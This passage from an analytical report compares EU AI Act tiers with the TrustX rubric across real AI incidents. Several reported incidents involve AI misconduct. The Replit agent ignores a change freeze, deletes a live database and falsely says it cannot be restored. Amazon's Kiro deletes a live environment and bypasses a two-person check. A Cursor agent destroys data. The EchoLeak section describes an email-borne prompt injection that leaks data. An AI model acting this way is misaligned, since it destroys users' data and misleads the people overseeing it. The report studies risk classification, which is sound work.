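| Ordinary use | Deloitte's report, Character.AI's companions | Replit's coding agent, Amazon's Kiro |

The use-based tier applies the Article 6 test in the EU AI Act as if each system had been on sale in the EU. The architecture-based tier comes from the TrustX rubric, in which a single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier. Liu and colleagues published the rubric in July 2026, after all these events except the Waymo suspension. They wrote it for agents that organisations build themselves, so applying it to commercial products goes beyond its intended use. Both schemes also look better here than they would have at the time, because anyone scoring a system afterwards knows what went wrong.

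Both schemes would put Waymo's cars in the top tier, whether they are on freeways, where California suspended them, or on city streets, where they still drive.

### Workday's hiring software

Workday sells employers software for managing recruitment. In a federal lawsuit in California, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that its AI features discriminated against them. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a May 2025 order in the case, describes Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs also allege that a second tool learns which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommends members of those groups less often.

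The court has so far ruled on who may sue and on what grounds, but not on whether any discrimination happened. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue as a group. The bar for this step is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

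Workday lost twice more in mid-2026, according to Law360's case tracker, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The claims under California law stay in the case, and Workday can't immediately appeal a ruling that lets applicants sue over disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no such claim, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

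More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination group, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that employers' own staff decide whom to reject. Workday also says applicants describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as at the nearly 500 that had not.

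That last argument is weaker than it sounds because the outcomes in question are rejection and silence, which unsuccessful applicants get almost everywhere. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, with and without the feature. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data doesn't include it. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

Candidate Skills Match would almost certainly be high-risk under the Act because it evaluates and profiles candidates. Having a recruiter make the final decision does not lower its tier. Under TrustX, the tool scores 1 for both autonomy and action authority if a recruiter makes every decision, so its tier would be medium or high depending on how the assessor classifies CVs.

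Only the Act explicitly addresses the alleged failure. It will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. None of the twelve TrustX dimensions concerns unfair treatment, so a tool that only gives advice could rank older applicants lower and still get a low score on most of them. The rubric's top tier does call for outside validation, which might include a bias test if the validator chose to run one.

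Even if the allegations are true, it is unclear whether the Act's requirement would have prevented the alleged bias. Testing for age bias requires knowing or estimating applicants' ages, which has also proved difficult in the lawsuit.

### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr says that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records himself.

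SaaStr considers the shared database the biggest problem. The agent was developing the app on the same database that held the live data, and nobody at SaaStr had realised this. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, since Replit's platform could not enforce one.

Annex III does not list building an app for a business community, so the agent would be in the Act's lowest tier, though transparency duties might apply. The Act would not have required a safeguard against deletion.

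The TrustX rubric does much better. Liu and colleagues add an extension for coding assistants with four deployment models. The first only suggests code, the second edits files with approval, the third works alone for half an hour or more, and the fourth has access to live production, cloud or regulated systems. They expect agents of the fourth kind to be high-risk. The extension also lists 20 risk factors, including access to production systems and unbounded autonomous work, which together come close to describing what happened at SaaStr. The list appeared a year after the deletion, so it isn't evidence that the rubric would have predicted the failure.

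Even with the rubric, an assessor who made the same assumption as Lemkin might have chosen the second or third deployment model and rated the agent medium-risk. The rubric gives the right tier only if someone first checks which database the agent can reach.

The measures attached to the tiers are also too general for the problem. Medium-risk agents need a kill switch, but it only helps if a person uses it in time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a coding agent from Cursor that deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token meant for managing internet domains that also allowed it to destroy live data. In another of their cases, a user watched an agent delete her emails and couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200.

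Outside validation, a measure for high-risk agents, might have revealed the shared database. Replit responded to the incident by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its data restoration system and began work on a planning mode, in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr believes separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely but doubts that a planning mode can enforce a freeze. Wang, Alam and colleagues used a similar fix as the control in their replication of this incident.

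### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the *Financial Times*' account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter.

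Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, with no customer contacting the company about it. Amazon also told reporters that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

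The two sides also disagree about whether this was an isolated event. The Decoder reports that several employees described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two accounts of the December outage disagree about blame, but both describe an agent using an engineer's overly broad permissions on a live system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that two people normally had to approve such changes, and that Kiro bypassed this check because it had inherited the engineer's access. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. Companies should therefore worry about permissions whether or not a tool uses AI, and assessors are right to examine them.

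A tool that maintains a spending dashboard would be in the Act's lowest tier. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a dashboard that shows customers their bills is unlikely to be one. Under the TrustX rubric, Kiro would probably be high-risk because it has access to production systems. The list of risk factors includes both that access and bypassing code review.

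An assessor who relies on Kiro's default settings could still score its autonomy too low. Kiro scores 1 if it asks before every action, but the agent in the incident had more freedom than the defaults suggest. Scores therefore need to be based on the actual deployment, including the permissions of whoever starts the agent.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. That control is the most likely to have prevented the outage, provided that the reviewer read the request and the agent couldn't inherit the reviewer's approval too. A high-tier rating would have drawn attention to Kiro, but the rubric recommends basic human involvement even for low-risk agents, and following that advice might have been enough to prevent the outage.

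### Deloitte's report

The consulting firm Deloitte produced a report for an Australian government department under an A$440,000 contract. The report contained academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trace the errors to a set of tools based on GPT-4o. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

Drafting a consultancy report is not a listed use, so the software would be in the Act's lowest tier. Among the TrustX examples, the software is closest to a knowledge assistant, which is medium-risk because it remembers the session and may read internal documents. Public accounts of the Deloitte tools give too little detail for a firmer score.

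Neither tier reflects the danger of invented references. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from high-risk systems. The core TrustX rubric has no dimension for accuracy, although its extension for coding assistants lists invented software packages as a risk factor.

The obvious control is to look up every reference. General human review is less reliable because a correctly formatted false reference looks real to a reader who doesn't search for it. Software could do some of the lookups by checking citations against an outside library catalogue. Under the rubric, however, a connection to a third-party system scores 3 for system reach, so adding the check would move the drafting tool into the top tier. That tier would be reasonable if the connection exposed confidential drafts, but the check would also make the tool less likely to produce false references like those in the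 Deloitte case.

### Character.AI's companions

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a boy who began using it in April 2023 and formed an intense romantic attachment to one of its characters over the next ten months. He grew isolated from family and friends, although his mother tried to limit his use. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. The lawsuit over his death alleges that the chatbot fuelled an obsessive attachment.

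This section includes the death, although it came before the Act entered into force, because it is unusually well documented. A lawsuit's allegations do not establish how much the chatbot contributed, but the case resembles others, such as that of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of growing dependence on Eliza, another company's companion chatbot, which had reinforced his climate anxiety.

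Companionship is not a listed use in Annex III, so the provider of a companion chatbot would normally have only transparency duties, chiefly to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The chatbot could also be illegal under Article 5, which bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Unless the chatbot also counts as a medical device, the Act has no tier between these very light duties and a ban that would require the provider to test how it treats a distressed teenager before releasing it.

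Disclosing that a chatbot is software helps with deception more than with attachment. In another case from the same collection, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. A clear, repeated notice might have helped him, but a teenager can know that a character is software and still become attached to it.

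The companion's TrustX tier depends on how the assessor interprets the blast radius dimension. Under the rubric, anything public-facing scores 3, which would make the companion high-risk. But Liu and colleagues count customer-facing question-and-answer systems as knowledge assistants, which they score 1. An assessor who followed that example would rate the companion medium-risk, unless it had long-term memory.

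If the companion did reach the top tier, continuous monitoring could have helped, provided the company was watching for signs of distress and knew how to respond. The rubric gives the company no particular reason to do either, because its dimensions cover memory, permissions and data but not how a user's reliance on the system might change.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is outside the grid because nobody has documented any harm to a customer. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make the assistant leak data. The user did not have to click on the email, but did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. Kumar and colleagues therefore record an assistant-level system and a demonstrated capability, even though the title of a paper on EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit.

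A general office assistant would be outside the Act's high-risk tier unless its provider also promoted it for listed uses. An autonomy scale would rank it low too, since it acts only when a user asks. The full TrustX rubric is more informative because it covers what data the assistant can read and how data can leave. An assistant with access to regulated or highly valuable company data scores 3 for data sensitivity, so it would be high-risk in many companies.

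Data egress is the dimension closest to the actual weakness, and its score depends on what the assessor knows. Before the disclosure, an assessor who trusted Microsoft's filters might have called the outputs constrained and given a 1. An assessor who knew that a reply could carry data to an outside server would have given a 3. The top tier's requirement for outside validation fits this case well, because outside researchers found the problem.

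### How the tiers compare

The table uses the most plausible tier for each system as it was before the event.

| Case | Tier under the Act | TrustX tier | Scheme that names the failure | Control most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (alleged) | High-risk | Medium or high | The Act | Testing for bias, if ages are known |
| Replit | Lowest | High, if the assessor knows about the shared database | TrustX | Separate databases |
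| Kiro | Lowest | High | TrustX | Peer review of changes to live systems |
| Deloitte | Lowest | Medium | Neither | Looking up each reference |
| Character.AI | Transparency duties, or banned | Medium or high | Neither, though the Act's ban comes close | Monitoring for distress and dependence |
| EchoLeak (no known harm) | Lowest | Probably high | TrustX, in part | Outside testing, filters on emails and replies |
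| Waymo | High-risk | High | Neither | Limits on where the cars drive |

The TrustX column has no low-risk systems. Workday, Deloitte and Character.AI appear under "simple architecture" in the first table because most people would describe their products that way, but the rubric puts all three in the medium or high tier. Flagging Replit and Kiro counts in the rubric's favor, but less than the table suggests, because the rubric would give the same tier to every coding agent with similar access, including those that have never deleted anything. The Act similarly treats every tool that ranks applicants as high-risk. Because the table contains only failures, it can't show how many harmless systems either scheme would have flagged.

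The Act puts Replit and Kiro in its lowest tier, along with the online shop's coding agent, because building and maintaining software is not a listed use. Legislators could add software maintenance to Annex III, but that would also cover a tool that suggests corrections for a programmer to type in. To exclude such tools, legislators would have to define the entry partly by the agent's permissions, which are part of its architecture.

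The rubric works least well when a system's output causes harm through a person. In the Workday case, the alleged harm depends on recruiters or employers' settings acting on a grade. Deloitte's staff put invented references into a report, and the boy who used Character.AI was harmed, according to the lawsuit, by the conversation itself. None of these systems needed permission to change a database or spend money. The main group in Kumar and colleagues' registry excludes such cases, so it would not reveal this gap either.

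In these cases, greater autonomy didn't mean more severe harm. Lemkin recovered his data, and Amazon says that no customer asked about the outage, while the worst outcome involved a chatbot that only talked. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but they do show that a system with low autonomy can still cause harm.

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these failures for either classification method to capture. A use-based law could cover Character.AI by listing companionship as a high-risk purpose, but it would miss a general assistant that someone gradually starts to treat as a friend. An architecture-based rubric could add points for memory or an invented personality, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that repeated conversation is enough to cause emotional dependence, even without autonomy.

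Autonomy does matter for another kind of reliance, in which people stop supervising a system that usually works. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. An autonomy scale gives an assessor reason to expect this problem, because it records when a person must supervise a system that performs most of the task.

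Emotional dependence develops after launch and varies between users. Age, isolation and hours of use probably matter, and a provider can't know all of these when it assigns a tier. Liu and colleagues advise organisations to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, but a user can come to depend on a companion chatbot without any of the three changing.
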